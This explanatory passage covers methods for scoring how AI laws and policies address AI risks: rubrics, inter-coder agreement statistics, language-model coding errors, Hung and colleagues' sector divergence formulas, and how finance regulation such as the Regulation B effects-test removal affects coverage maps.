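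An assessor can add optional fields from Slattery and colleagues' second taxonomy alongside the effective date. These fields record whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after the system goes into use.

Provision records keep detail that can't be recovered from a document score, and researchers can always use the records to compute document scores later, for instance by taking the highest score in each document.

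### Scoring a real sentence

The MIT rubric has scores for no coverage, minimal coverage (2) and good coverage (3). A mention that earns a 2 is at most a few sentences long and describes no specific measures. The procedures that earn a 3 typically fill at least a paragraph.

Another important rule is that the text has to address *the risk itself*. A document that sets up committees and oversight procedures covers "governance failure" only if it also describes how those arrangements might fail or become ineffective.

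The 2023 executive order provides a good sentence to practise on, although a later president has revoked it. It states that "AI should not be deployed in ways that undermine rights, worsen job quality". The same sentence goes on to list "undue worker surveillance", weaker market competition, new health and safety risks, and "harmful labor-force disruptions". Taken alone, it could be coded like this:

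| MIT subdomain | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 2 | The sentence names worse jobs and labour disruption but sets out no procedure |
| Compromise of privacy | 1 or 2 | Surveillance of workers may involve inferring private information, but the sentence doesn't say so |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 1 or 2 | Weaker competition could concentrate power, but the coder has to supply that step |
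| Competitive dynamics | 1 | The word "competition" appears, but this subdomain concerns developers who race to release unsafe systems |
| Governance failure | 1 | The sentence limits the use of AI and doesn't discuss failures of oversight |

Two of the five rows are arguable, which is normal. The usual remedy is a codebook, a set of written rulings on how all coders should handle cases such as worker surveillance. Without one, each coder will decide alone, and may decide differently on different days.

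Other rubrics would score this sentence differently. AIR 2024 gives company policies full marks for naming specific risks within a category and half marks for a general mention. The sentence does very well by that standard because it yields four detailed categories on workers. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), a forum post, uses a scale from 0 to 3 and counts only what an instrument mandates, so aspirational language in a preamble gets 1 at most. A statement of principle like this one would probably get 1. The same sentence can therefore get a top, middle or low score, depending on whether the rubric is based on naming, procedure or obligation.

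The choice also affects the totals. AIR 2024 found 23 of its 45 third-tier categories in EU texts when it included recitals, but only seven with mandatory requirements in the AI Act. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because the 23 also include risks from the EU's data-protection law.

The MIT rubric has a gap between 2 and 3, as one provision of the EU AI Act shows. The provision bans AI that "exploits any of the vulnerabilities of a person" or group due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't match the description of a 2, because a ban is a specific measure, or of a 3, because it contains no procedure. One coder might score it lower because it is short, and another might score it higher because it forbids something outright. The risk category is also debatable. AIR 2024 puts this ban under hate and toxicity, while a coder using the MIT list would more likely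 choose targeted manipulation.

Findings that hold up across different lists and rubrics therefore deserve more trust. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scored 21 prominent instruments, including Anthropic's safety policy, against 29 risks. The highest average score was 1.04 out of 3, for alignment and control, and the lowest was 0.30, for economic and systemic risks. In Hung and colleagues' collection, by contrast, only 38 of the 684 documents mention AI systems that pursue goals of their own. This difference probably comes mostly from the choice of documents, since the post covers instruments chosen partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI. But economic risks are poorly covered in both studies, even though the documents, lists and scoring rules differ.

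### Language models as coders

CSET reports that in the October 2025 pilot, the MIT team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

Each reviewer made 144 judgements, one for each of 24 risks in six documents, and many were presumably blanks. A test of that size can rule out a bad model, but it can't show how well the chosen model recognises a rare risk. If none of the six documents mentioned multi-agent risks, the pilot couldn't test whether the models would detect them.

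Even a small error rate matters for rare risks. The model found multi-agent risks in nine of the 684 federal documents. If it missed them in 1% of the other 675, the true number would be about 16. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it is using spot-checks until a systematic validation study is finished. Checking the documents the model marked as covering a risk shows whether that coverage is real. To confirm a gap, someone also has to read a random sample of the documents it marked as *not* covering the risk.

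The project's April 2026 update changed the scale from five points to three, according to the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, which describes the new scale as more reliable. The team also rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident. A shorter scale almost always improves agreement, partly because coders have fewer ways to disagree. Two people who once gave a text 4 and 5 may now both give it 3. If they were only guessing at the finer distinction, little is lost. But the two rounds can't safely be compared. Governance failure ranks first among the most covered risks in the pilot's summary, while system security ranks first on the current dashboard. Since the scale, the prompts and the set of documents changed in between, the new order doesn't show that lawmakers changed their priorities.

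Governance failure is also the category the model handles worst. It concerns oversight that is too weak or too slow, but almost any law on AI contains words like "oversight" and "risk management". The newsletter reports that such broad terms lead the model to find governance failure where a text merely describes governance. The rule about addressing the risk itself is meant to prevent this mistake. The *AI Governance Map* noted that the model handled the category too poorly to support the conclusion that governance failure is among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current dashboard still warns that the model over-attributes coverage when a text contains governance-related language, and that the scores are only indicative.

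This should make readers wary of the 267 federal documents that supposedly mention governance failure, the second-highest count of any risk. If half of them were errors, the category would drop to seventh. No published figure gives the error rate, so an assessor using this row should recode at least a sample by hand.

The newsletter mentions two other error patterns. The model does not reliably distinguish neighbouring stages of an AI system's life, such as deployment and monitoring. It also depends on explicit sector terms, so it could miss a duty on banks in a text that never names banking or finance.

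Semitsu and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters. They compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of nine other documents under the 15 Japanese activity headings, a type of comparison called a crosswalk. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the relevant activities once. Five other models then each summarised the two documents in each pair under every heading and rated their similarity from 0 to 5. All five used the same extracts, prompts and settings, but their results still differed, especially on labelling and tracing AI-generated content.

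Three experts then scored two of the document pairs. The models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average, which is a lot on a scale of 0 to 5. The size of that difference depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of expert, changing by 0.43 to 0.70 points between models but only about 0.3 between experts.

The experts saw the machine-written summaries and comparisons before they scored, which may have made their scores more alike than they would otherwise have been. Even so, the standard deviation of their scores was above 1 in eight of the 30 comparisons. For one pair of documents, they gave scores of 4, 5 and 2 on international cooperation. The models received neither a detailed scoring guide nor worked examples, and better instructions might have brought their scores closer to the experts'. The study also left out the step that matters most for finding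 gaps, deciding which passages are relevant, because a single model had already done it.

Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. That would reduce the errors peculiar to individual models but wouldn't correct an error they share, for example if all five wrongly coded "risk management" as governance failure. They also suggest using the output as a draft for human review, which seems safer when a blank cell may be reported as a gap in the law.

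### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two coders agree. It is misleading when most items are blank, which is the usual situation in this field. Suppose two coders each read 100 provisions and decide whether they cover voice-cloning fraud:

| | Second coder: covered | Second coder: none |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: covered** | 2 | 5 |
| **First coder: none** | 5 | 88 |

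The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 items. But the first coder marked 93 of them "none", so a third person who marked every item "none" without reading it would agree with the first coder more often than the second coder did.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder marked 7% of the provisions as "covered" and 93% as "none". If they had done so at random, both would have chosen "none" 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.49% of the time and "covered" 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 86.98%. Observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) ÷ (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23. This is poor, since a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is exactly 0 for the person who didn't read anything.

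In the raw table, the two coders each marked seven provisions as covered, but they agreed on only two of the 12 that at least one of them marked. A report that gave only totals would make their work look identical.

Other corrections for chance agreement can give very different results from kappa. The test of AGORA's tags, which found average agreement of 0.83, used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, AC1 is about 0.89. An AC1 of 0.83 therefore shouldn't be compared with a kappa of 0.83, though this doesn't show that AGORA's tags are unreliable. Kappa tends to be low when a category is very rare, even if the coders are careful. It is best to publish the table of agreements and disagreements with whichever statistic the assessor prefers.

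A weighted kappa also makes sense on a scale like MIT's, because it penalises a disagreement between 1 and 3 more heavily than one between 1 and 2. A random sample of 100 provisions might include none on a rare risk, which would leave nothing to test. An assessor can therefore add provisions flagged by a keyword search, as long as the results for the two groups are kept separate.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

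Two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong if they misread the law in the same way or look in the same wrong place. In a well-known example from corporate law, La Porta and three other economists published the antidirector rights index in 1998, which scored how well different countries' laws protect shareholders. More than a hundred articles later used it.

The legal scholar Holger Spamann later recoded the index with help from local lawyers. In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), he corrected the scores of 33 of 46 countries. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53, and he warned that many results based on the original index might not hold with the corrected values.

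Even the index's simple-looking questions, such as whether shareholders can vote by post, can be hard to answer, because the answer may depend on whether a company can opt out of the rule or whether the coder reads court decisions as well as the statute. AI law raises the same difficulties, with less case law to settle them. An assessor should therefore attach an exact legal citation to every score, so that somebody who knows the jurisdiction can check it. Where the assessor found no provision to cite, a record of the search should replace the citation.

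Public-health researchers have a routine for this kind of careful work, which they call policy surveillance. In the version promoted by Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research, two people independently answer a fixed set of factual questions about each jurisdiction's law, citing the text behind each answer, and then meet to resolve their differences. If a question keeps causing disagreement, they rewrite it and recode the earlier jurisdictions. Teams typically double-code everything at first, then double-code only a sample, often about a fifth, once disagreement falls below roughly 5%.

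That 5% threshold can hide disagreement about rare provisions, because coders agree on most states simply by marking the provision absent, a problem kappa is designed to address. If only three states in 50 have a voice-cloning duty, two coders could disagree about two of those three and still have a disagreement rate of only 4%. Assessors of AI law would do better to double-code every provision that either a person or a model has marked as covered, plus a random sample of the rest.

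The factual questions are also worth copying, because it is easier to agree on whether a provision names a risk such as fraud, whether it requires or forbids an act, who has to comply, and which authority can penalise a breach than on how well the provision covers the risk. The answers correspond closely to the first four levels of coverage. The questions also work for the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people, which doesn't fit the three-point rubric. The ban forbids an act, and the coder can record whom it binds and where the penalty appears.

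When two coders settle a disagreement, their original answers should stay on file next to the agreed one. Kappa has to be calculated from the original answers, because after the discussion the coders agree on everything.

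## Turning codes into coverage scores

The coders produce a large grid of scores. In Hung and colleagues' study, the grid has 684 rows, one for each US federal document, and 24 columns, one for each risk. That makes 16,416 cells, too many to take in, so the assessor has to reduce them to a few figures. Different methods can give very different figures, even when all of them are correct. The average of all the cells is about 1.21, on a scale where 1 means that the document leaves the risk out, which makes federal coverage look close to nil. But if each risk gets the highest score that any document received on it, 22 of the 24 risks get a 3, the top mark.

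### Breadth and depth

Hung and colleagues took the federal documents in AGORA whose last major activity, such as a bill's introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model had scored each document from 1 to 3 on the 24 risks and, separately, on 14 sectors of the economy. The study's two basic measures are simple:

breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ all 684 documents

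depth = documents with the top score for the risk ÷ documents that mention the risk

Both also work for sectors. These are some of the results for risks:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 23.4% | 38.8% |
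| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 5.6% | 44.7% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| AI welfare (the treatment of possibly sentient AI) | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

No risk has a depth above 50%. Toxic content comes closest, with 17 of 38 documents.

A low depth score can be misread as a lack of detailed documents. Security and transparency have almost the same number of detailed documents, 73 and 72, but security has half the depth because many more documents mention it in passing. If members of Congress introduced 100 more bills with a single sentence each on AI security, its depth would fall from 22% to 17%, though nobody would have lost any protection. The count of detailed documents is a better measure of how much detailed text exists.

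Depth is also unstable when few documents mention a risk. One additional detailed document on multi-agent risks would raise their depth from 11% to 20%. Hung and colleagues flag all figures based on 34 or fewer documents and advise caution with them.

Public administration appears in 392 documents (269 in detail) and national security in 415 (282 in detail). They are the only two sectors with a depth above 50%, which isn't very surprising, since executive orders and many federal statutes mainly direct the government's own agencies. Health care appears in 170 documents (67 in detail), finance in 93 (36 in detail), and management and administrative support in 36 (none in detail).

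### The survey of 272 experts

Counts alone can't show whether 93 documents on finance are too few. For comparison, Hung and colleagues used a survey by their own research group, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, each member sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and may then change their own answer. The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most eminent member, and the repetition is meant to clear up disagreements that come only from misread definitions.

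This survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters differs by risk. Lack of transparency had 163 raters, fraud had 93, AI welfare had 48 and environmental harm had 34.

The experts estimated how severe each risk would be over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, if governments and companies added no new AI-specific safeguards. Hung and colleagues' scores use the experts' ratings of how vulnerable each of the 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), rather than these severity estimates.

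Vulnerability here consists of exposure, which is how far people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it, and sensitivity, which is how much harm would follow if the risk materialised. Neither measures how much law a sector needs, because an extremely vulnerable sector may already have strict rules or may face a risk that law can do little about.

The definition of each sector also affects what the scores measure. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the survey, defines the finance sector as organisations such as banks, insurers, investment firms and payment processors, so it excludes a family that pays a ransom after a call with a cloned voice. The survey has a separate category for members of the public, whom the panel rated highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but Hung and colleagues' comparison leaves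 that category out. Their finance figures therefore cover fraud only as a problem for financial organisations, which is part of what a law on cloned voices claims to address.

Saeri and colleagues count a rating as consensus only if at least 90% of the answers lie within one point of the median and more than 60% are exactly on it. The panel agreed most on the extreme ratings and least on the middle ones. When the experts rated groups such as developers and users, they reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The sector ratings show a similar pattern.

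Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may also be more concerned about AI risk than other experts, because its members specialise in the subject and some put themselves forward. About four-fifths of the members came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis, but the funding is relevant because finance has the largest shortfall of any sector.

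### From a rating to a divergence

The next step is to compare the ratings with the documents. Finance and fraud make a good example.

First, Hung and colleagues convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised vulnerability = (rating − 1) ÷ 4

The panel rated finance 5 for fraud, which becomes (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1.0.

The second figure is the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk

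Finance appears in 20% of the 160 documents that mention fraud, or about 32, so its sector share is 0.20. The difference between the two figures is the attention divergence:

attention divergence = normalised vulnerability − sector share = 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80

A positive result means the sector gets less attention than its rating would suggest, and a negative one means it gets more.

This ignores whether the 32 documents contain anything useful, so a second score adds depth. Suppose 40% of them give good coverage. (The 40% is an assumption for this example.) Hung and colleagues first adjust the depth so that it can't fall below a floor of 0.1:

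adjusted depth = floor + (1 − floor) × depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.46

They then combine sector share and adjusted depth by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives their geometric mean:

coverage = √(sector share × adjusted depth) = √(0.20 × 0.46) ≈ 0.30

integrated governance divergence = normalised vulnerability − coverage ≈ 1.0 − 0.30 = 0.70

A geometric mean is low if either of its inputs is low, so a sector can't score well just because many documents mention it briefly. Without the floor, a sector with 32 brief mentions and no detailed ones would get a coverage score of zero, the same as a sector that no document mentions.

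In the example, accounting for depth improves the score, lowering the divergence from 0.80 to 0.70, even though 60% of the documents are superficial. This happens because a geometric mean always lies between its two inputs, and the depth score of 0.46 is higher than the original coverage of 0.20. For a sector that appears in 60% of the documents, the same depth score would lower coverage from 0.60 to about 0.53.

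The second formula therefore makes sectors that few documents mention look better than sectors that many mention, even when both are covered at equal depth. Hung and colleagues found that the information and national security sectors look worse once depth is included, and they take this as confirmation that depth is worth measuring. It is, but some of the change may come from the formula itself.

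Each sector now has 24 divergences, one per risk. The last step combines them into a total called the root mean square:

total = √(sum of the 24 squared divergences ÷ 24)

Squaring gives extra weight to large divergences. With only three risks, a sector with divergences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would have a total of 0.50, while one with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would have a total of about 0.60, even though both average 0.5. That is a reasonable choice for someone looking for serious gaps, since several small gaps should not offset a very large one.

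### Finance and health care

Finance has the largest total for attention divergence. The panel gave it a median vulnerability rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but it appears in fewer than 30% of the documents on any of the seven risk domains. On the integrated score, finance and health care are furthest below their rated vulnerability. Both sectors already have extensive general regulation, which AGORA mostly leaves out, so these results can't show that either is under-regulated.

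Public administration, by contrast, appears in more than half of the documents on every risk domain. Only three of its ratings are above 4, and its attention divergence is among the smallest.

A sector can also get plenty of attention overall but little for a particular risk. The panel agreed that national security is among the sectors most vulnerable to false or misleading information, but only 44% of the documents on that risk mention the sector. Hung and colleagues point out that some national security documents may be classified and therefore missing from AGORA.

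They describe the totals as a relative ranking of sectors, and warn against reading them as measures of a gap's size or as evidence that regulation has failed. They sometimes go further in their discussion, for example by suggesting that the supply of regulatory guidance lags behind the demand implied by the ratings. But the experts rated how vulnerable each sector is, not how much guidance it should have.

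### How far to trust the ranking

Hung and colleagues tested two of their own choices. Halving the floor from 0.1 to 0.05 made health care and national security swap places. For finance and fraud, it changes the integrated divergence only from about 0.70 to 0.71. Removing AI welfare from the calculation also swapped a few neighbouring sectors, but finance still had the largest attention divergence.

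The AI welfare check was necessary because no document mentions that risk. Its sector share is therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Hung and colleagues in effect treat it as zero, so the full vulnerability rating counts as divergence. They write that this raises every sector's total, which is true compared with a case where some documents mention AI welfare, but not always compared with leaving the row out. If a sector's other 23 divergences were all 0.6 and its AI welfare rating were 5, including the row would raise its total to about 0.62. If the rating were 1, which converts to zero, the total would fall to about 0.59. Several sectors appear to have a rating of 1 for AI welfare.

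A better reason to drop the AI welfare row is that Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts, because the survey did not allow for AI systems being harmed and the experts interpreted the question in different ways. They warn against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. The version without AI welfare would have been a safer main result.

These checks show that the ranking is robust to small changes in the formula. They don't test whether the formula measures the right thing, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

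One problem is that vulnerability and sector share are different kinds of quantity. Vulnerability ratings are medians on a five-point scale, so one step changes the normalised figure by 0.25. For fraud, a sector share of 0.25 is 40 documents. The subtraction therefore equates a one-step change in the panel's rating of banks with 40 more documents that mention them, for no particular reason.

For the same reason, most of the divergences are bound to be positive. Finance's divergence on fraud could be zero only if all 160 documents mentioned finance, including any that deal only with plagiarism in universities. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a share of 100% isn't a sensible target. A positive divergence could therefore be meaningful only in its size relative to those of other sectors.

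Even the relative size can mislead when a country regulates one sector at a time. For example, experts might rate all 14 sectors 5 for fraud in each of two countries. Country A passes 14 detailed fraud laws, one for each sector. Country B passes a single law that lists all 14 sectors in one sentence and imposes no requirements.

| | Country A: 14 detailed laws | Country B: one vague law |
|---|---|---|
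| Sector share, for each sector | 1 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Attention divergence | 0.93 | 0 |
| Depth | 1.0 | 0 |
| Adjusted depth, with a floor of 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Coverage | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Integrated governance divergence | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Country B does better on both scores. With a floor of 0.05, its integrated divergence would rise to 0.78 and Country A would come out ahead, so the ranking here depends on the floor the researcher picked. The United States is more like Country A because much of its regulation is sector-specific, and this probably inflates the divergences for sectors with their own rules.

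Squaring also removes the direction of each divergence from the totals. If a sector has a normalised vulnerability of 0.5 and appears in 90% of the documents on a risk, its divergence is −0.4, which squares to 0.16, the same as for a sector that falls short by 0.4. A sector could therefore get a larger total because it received more attention than expected from its rating. Readers can find the direction only in the separate figures for each risk, which Hung and colleagues provide in an appendix.

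Sector share counts every document in which the sector and the risk both appear, even if the text doesn't connect them. A long defence bill that covers scam calls to veterans in one section and bank loans for chip factories in another would count towards finance's share of fraud. Some of the 32 documents may therefore not address fraud against banks at all. Coding each provision separately would solve this.

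Finally, proposed and enacted texts count equally. A bank-fraud bill that failed in three successive sessions adds three documents to finance's share and reduces its divergence each time, while an enacted statute that binds every bank in the country adds one. This is why Hung and colleagues claim to measure only documentary attention. They also note that their documents leave out general and state law, that the machine coding needs more extensive validation, and that a detailed measure may not work in practice.

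Repeating the analysis with only enacted documents would be a more informative check than changing the floor. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's sector dashboard already has a filter for enacted documents, so the data exist. Removing the failed bills could reorder the sectors, because Congress may not pass the same share of bills on finance as on national security.

### Averages and best scores

A more common way to summarise a coverage matrix is to average it. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* averages 609 cells, one for each pairing of its 21 prominent instruments and 29 risks. A cell gets 0 if the instrument doesn't address the risk, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement such as audits or penalties. The average is 0.64.

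The post also groups the 29 risks into eight categories, which gives a smaller matrix of 168 cells. Of these, 58% score 0, 30% score 1, 10% score 2 and 2% score 3. That 2% is three or four cells, and the post places them almost entirely in two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

The post concludes from these figures that the gap in AI governance is "enormous". The low share of 3s does support its narrower point that few of these instruments have any enforcement behind them. But the average of 0.64 is weak evidence of a gap, as a small example shows. Suppose a country has three laws and faces three risks, and each law deals fully with a different one:

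| | Fraud | Discrimination | Cyberattacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud Act | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Equal Treatment Act | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cybersecurity Act | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| **Best score for the risk** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3.0** |

The nine cells average 1.0, which means "mentioned" on this scale, even though each of the three risks has a law with specific provisions and enforcement. A country whose three laws each mentioned all three risks in a preamble, and did nothing more about them, would also average 1.0.

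The average can fall when the law improves. If the first country passes a good copyright act unrelated to these three risks, the matrix gains a row of zeros and the average drops to 0.75. Legislatures usually write laws about one subject at a time, so a matrix with many narrow laws will have a low average almost regardless of their quality.

The average is a good measure of how many risks a typical instrument deals with and how thoroughly, which is useful for comparing general frameworks that all claim to cover AI risk as a whole. An assessor needs the best score in each column to see whether a risk is unprotected, because the average can't show that.

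In the 21-instrument matrix, the two methods give quite different results. The alignment and control category, which concerns keeping AI systems under human direction, averages 1.04. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both voluntary company policies, have the highest score in that category, at 2.3. The binding EU AI Act scores 1.3. The security and conflict category averages 0.73, with Anthropic's policy again scoring 2.3 and the AI Act scoring 0.5.

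The best score for alignment and control is therefore 2.3 if voluntary policies count and nearer 1.3 if they don't. Assessors can include these policies when measuring what companies have said they will do, but when measuring what the law requires, they have to exclude them before finding the best score.

Anthropic's 2.3 is also hard to reconcile with the post's statement that no voluntary framework or company policy scores 3 on any individual risk. An average can't exceed 2 unless at least one of the scores is a 3. Either the statement is wrong or the category scores aren't simple averages. The scores and excerpts are public, so an assessor can check them before citing the figure.

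Best scores also have weaknesses, the worst being that a single error can make an uncovered risk look covered. In Hung and colleagues' grid, power centralisation and multi-agent risks each have a best score of 3 because of one document. If the model misread that document, or it was a bill that died in committee, the score doesn't show that enacted law covers the risk. Such errors become more likely as the number of documents grows. If a model wrongly gave the top score to only 1% of documents that didn't deserve it, a collection of 684 irrelevant documents would contain about seven false 3s, and the chance of at least one would be about 99.9%. Almost every risk will therefore look covered in a large machine-coded collection. A person has to read the documents behind each best score, but two or three per risk are often enough, which is much less work than checking the whole grid.

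The best score should also come from instruments that protect the same people at the same time. An EU penalty doesn't help someone in Texas, and even a strong law doesn't help anyone until it takes effect. A best score can also hide gaps among duty-bearers, since a 3 for fraud may come from a procedure that binds only state agencies. Recording the best score for each combination of risk and duty-bearer would show such a gap. It may also show that two laws that each score a 2 together cover everyone who needs to act.

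### Choosing weights

An average and a root mean square both weight every risk equally unless the assessor sets different weights. Equal weights can look neutral even though they give plagiarism and pandemics the same influence on the result if each has its own row. Giving some rows more weight requires someone to decide how much more.

*Policy Attributes and Rubrics*, an appendix to a scheme for scoring US AI bills, states its weights explicitly. It scores bills from 0 to 100 on each of a list of features and multiplies each score by a fixed weight. Within "safety and security", requirements to test AI systems have a weight of 25%, whistleblower protections and third-party audits have 10% each, and four other features share the remaining 55%.

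Suppose one bill gets full marks only for testing, and another gets full marks only for whistleblower protections and audits. Under the published weights, the first scores 25 and the second scores 20. If all seven features had the same weight, the first would score about 14 and the second about 29. So which bill scores higher on safety depends entirely on the weights. Someone who thinks companies will test honestly only if outsiders can check would probably reject the published weights, and the text of the bills couldn't settle the disagreement.

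The rubric also scores enforcement capacity only for antitrust, where the money, staff and powers of competition agencies make up 20% of the score. The rationale is that antitrust law mostly works through enforcement after the event. A bill that funded AI safety inspectors would get no direct credit for them, so comparisons between the areas are unreliable.

Weights based on severity are easier to defend because they come from a stated judgement about harm. The Delphi survey could supply several versions of them. Its five most severe risks have mean severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, so weights based on those means would hardly distinguish between them. The estimated chance of a catastrophe varies more, at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information, so weights based on it would make the first risk count about 1.7 times as much as the second. A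 third option is to use the experts' list of the risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI is eighth on that list but only 20th by severity.

The experts estimated severity on the assumption that existing practices continue, and those practices presumably include compliance with existing law. A risk that current law controls well should therefore already have a lower severity. Weighting by severity then partly counts the law's effect before the assessor measures it.

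Comparing severity with the coverage counts is still useful, even without a formula to combine them. Power centralisation ranks fourth for severity, with an 18% estimated chance of catastrophe, yet only 21 of the 684 federal documents mention it, one of them in detail. Competitive dynamics has about the same mean severity, but 251 documents mention it. No plausible weights would remove this contrast, so it is a more reliable finding than any weighted total.

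An assessor who uses weights should fix them before anyone sees the scores, for the same reason that the law's claims should be written down first. Publishing the unweighted result next to the weighted one also helps, because readers can then see whether the order of the risks depends on the weights.

### Which summary to use

| Question | Summary that answers it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
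| How often do documents bring up this risk? | Breadth | Failed and reintroduced bills inflate it |
| When they do, how often do they set out measures? | Depth | Extra passing mentions lower it |
| How many documents contain detailed measures? | Count of top scores | Long and short documents count the same |
| How much of the risk list does a typical instrument cover? | Average score | Narrow laws lower it, however good they are |
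| Does any law address this risk, and how fully? | Best score among binding instruments in force for the same people | One coding error can hide a gap |
| Which sectors should someone investigate first? | Ranking by attention or integrated divergence | General and sector-specific law may already fill the apparent gap |

Most claims about enacted laws concern the fifth question. A governor who says the state now protects people from cloned-voice fraud is claiming that at least one law does so, which can be true even if 200 other AI laws never mention fraud. The assessor should therefore start with the best score and name the provision that earned it. All of these summaries come from the same grid, so publishing it lets readers with a different question work out the answer themselves.

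## Laws that do not mention AI, and laws that overlap

The most serious objection to maps of AI law is that a best score reflects only the laws in the collection, and AI trackers leave out most laws that don't mention AI. A lender that refuses people credit because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. So a risk can look uncovered in every AI-specific document even though an older statute already forbids the conduct. Lawyers call such statutes generally applicable law.

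Finance and health care, the sectors that came out worst on Hung and colleagues' integrated score, are good places to test the objection.

### Finance

US bank supervisors have had joint guidance since 2011 on "model risk", the chance that decisions based on a model's output will have bad financial consequences. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance recommends testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards and having independent experts challenge them. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

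A footnote limits these principles to AI that is neither generative (producing text or images) nor agentic (carrying out tasks with some independence). They cover a machine-learning credit score but not a language-model chatbot that advises loan applicants. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general risk-management expectations for banks still apply to the excluded tools.

Even within its scope, the guidance binds nobody. Ignoring it won't bring supervisory criticism, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance alone reaches only the second level of the six-level scale, though there is a broad enforceable duty behind it. It also approaches risk from the bank's point of view, and a model that predicts repayment well but treats one group unfairly may never cost the bank anything. The Office of the Comptroller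 of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a fair-lending law, forbids discrimination against credit applicants on the basis of race, sex, age and other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which for almost 50 years recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group more than others, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice couldn't meet. The test suited machine learning well, because a model can use a variable that correlates with race without anyone intending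 it.

The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The new commentary covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristics, as quoted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* from NCLC, a consumer-advocacy organisation. According to Cullen LLP's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B*, the CFPB reasons that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other discrimination statutes. NCLC counters that Congress modelled the Act on an employment case that used the effects test, and that regulators of both parties accepted this for decades.

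The courts have not settled the question. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing in the first challenge runs until 12 January 2027, and that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) describes another lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Enforcement had changed before the rule did. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was no longer using the effects test and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

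An assessor who in June counted Regulation B as covering the finance gap would have had to mark part of that gap as uncovered again in July, even if no AI-specific law had changed. Assessors therefore need dated snapshots of general laws as well as AI laws.

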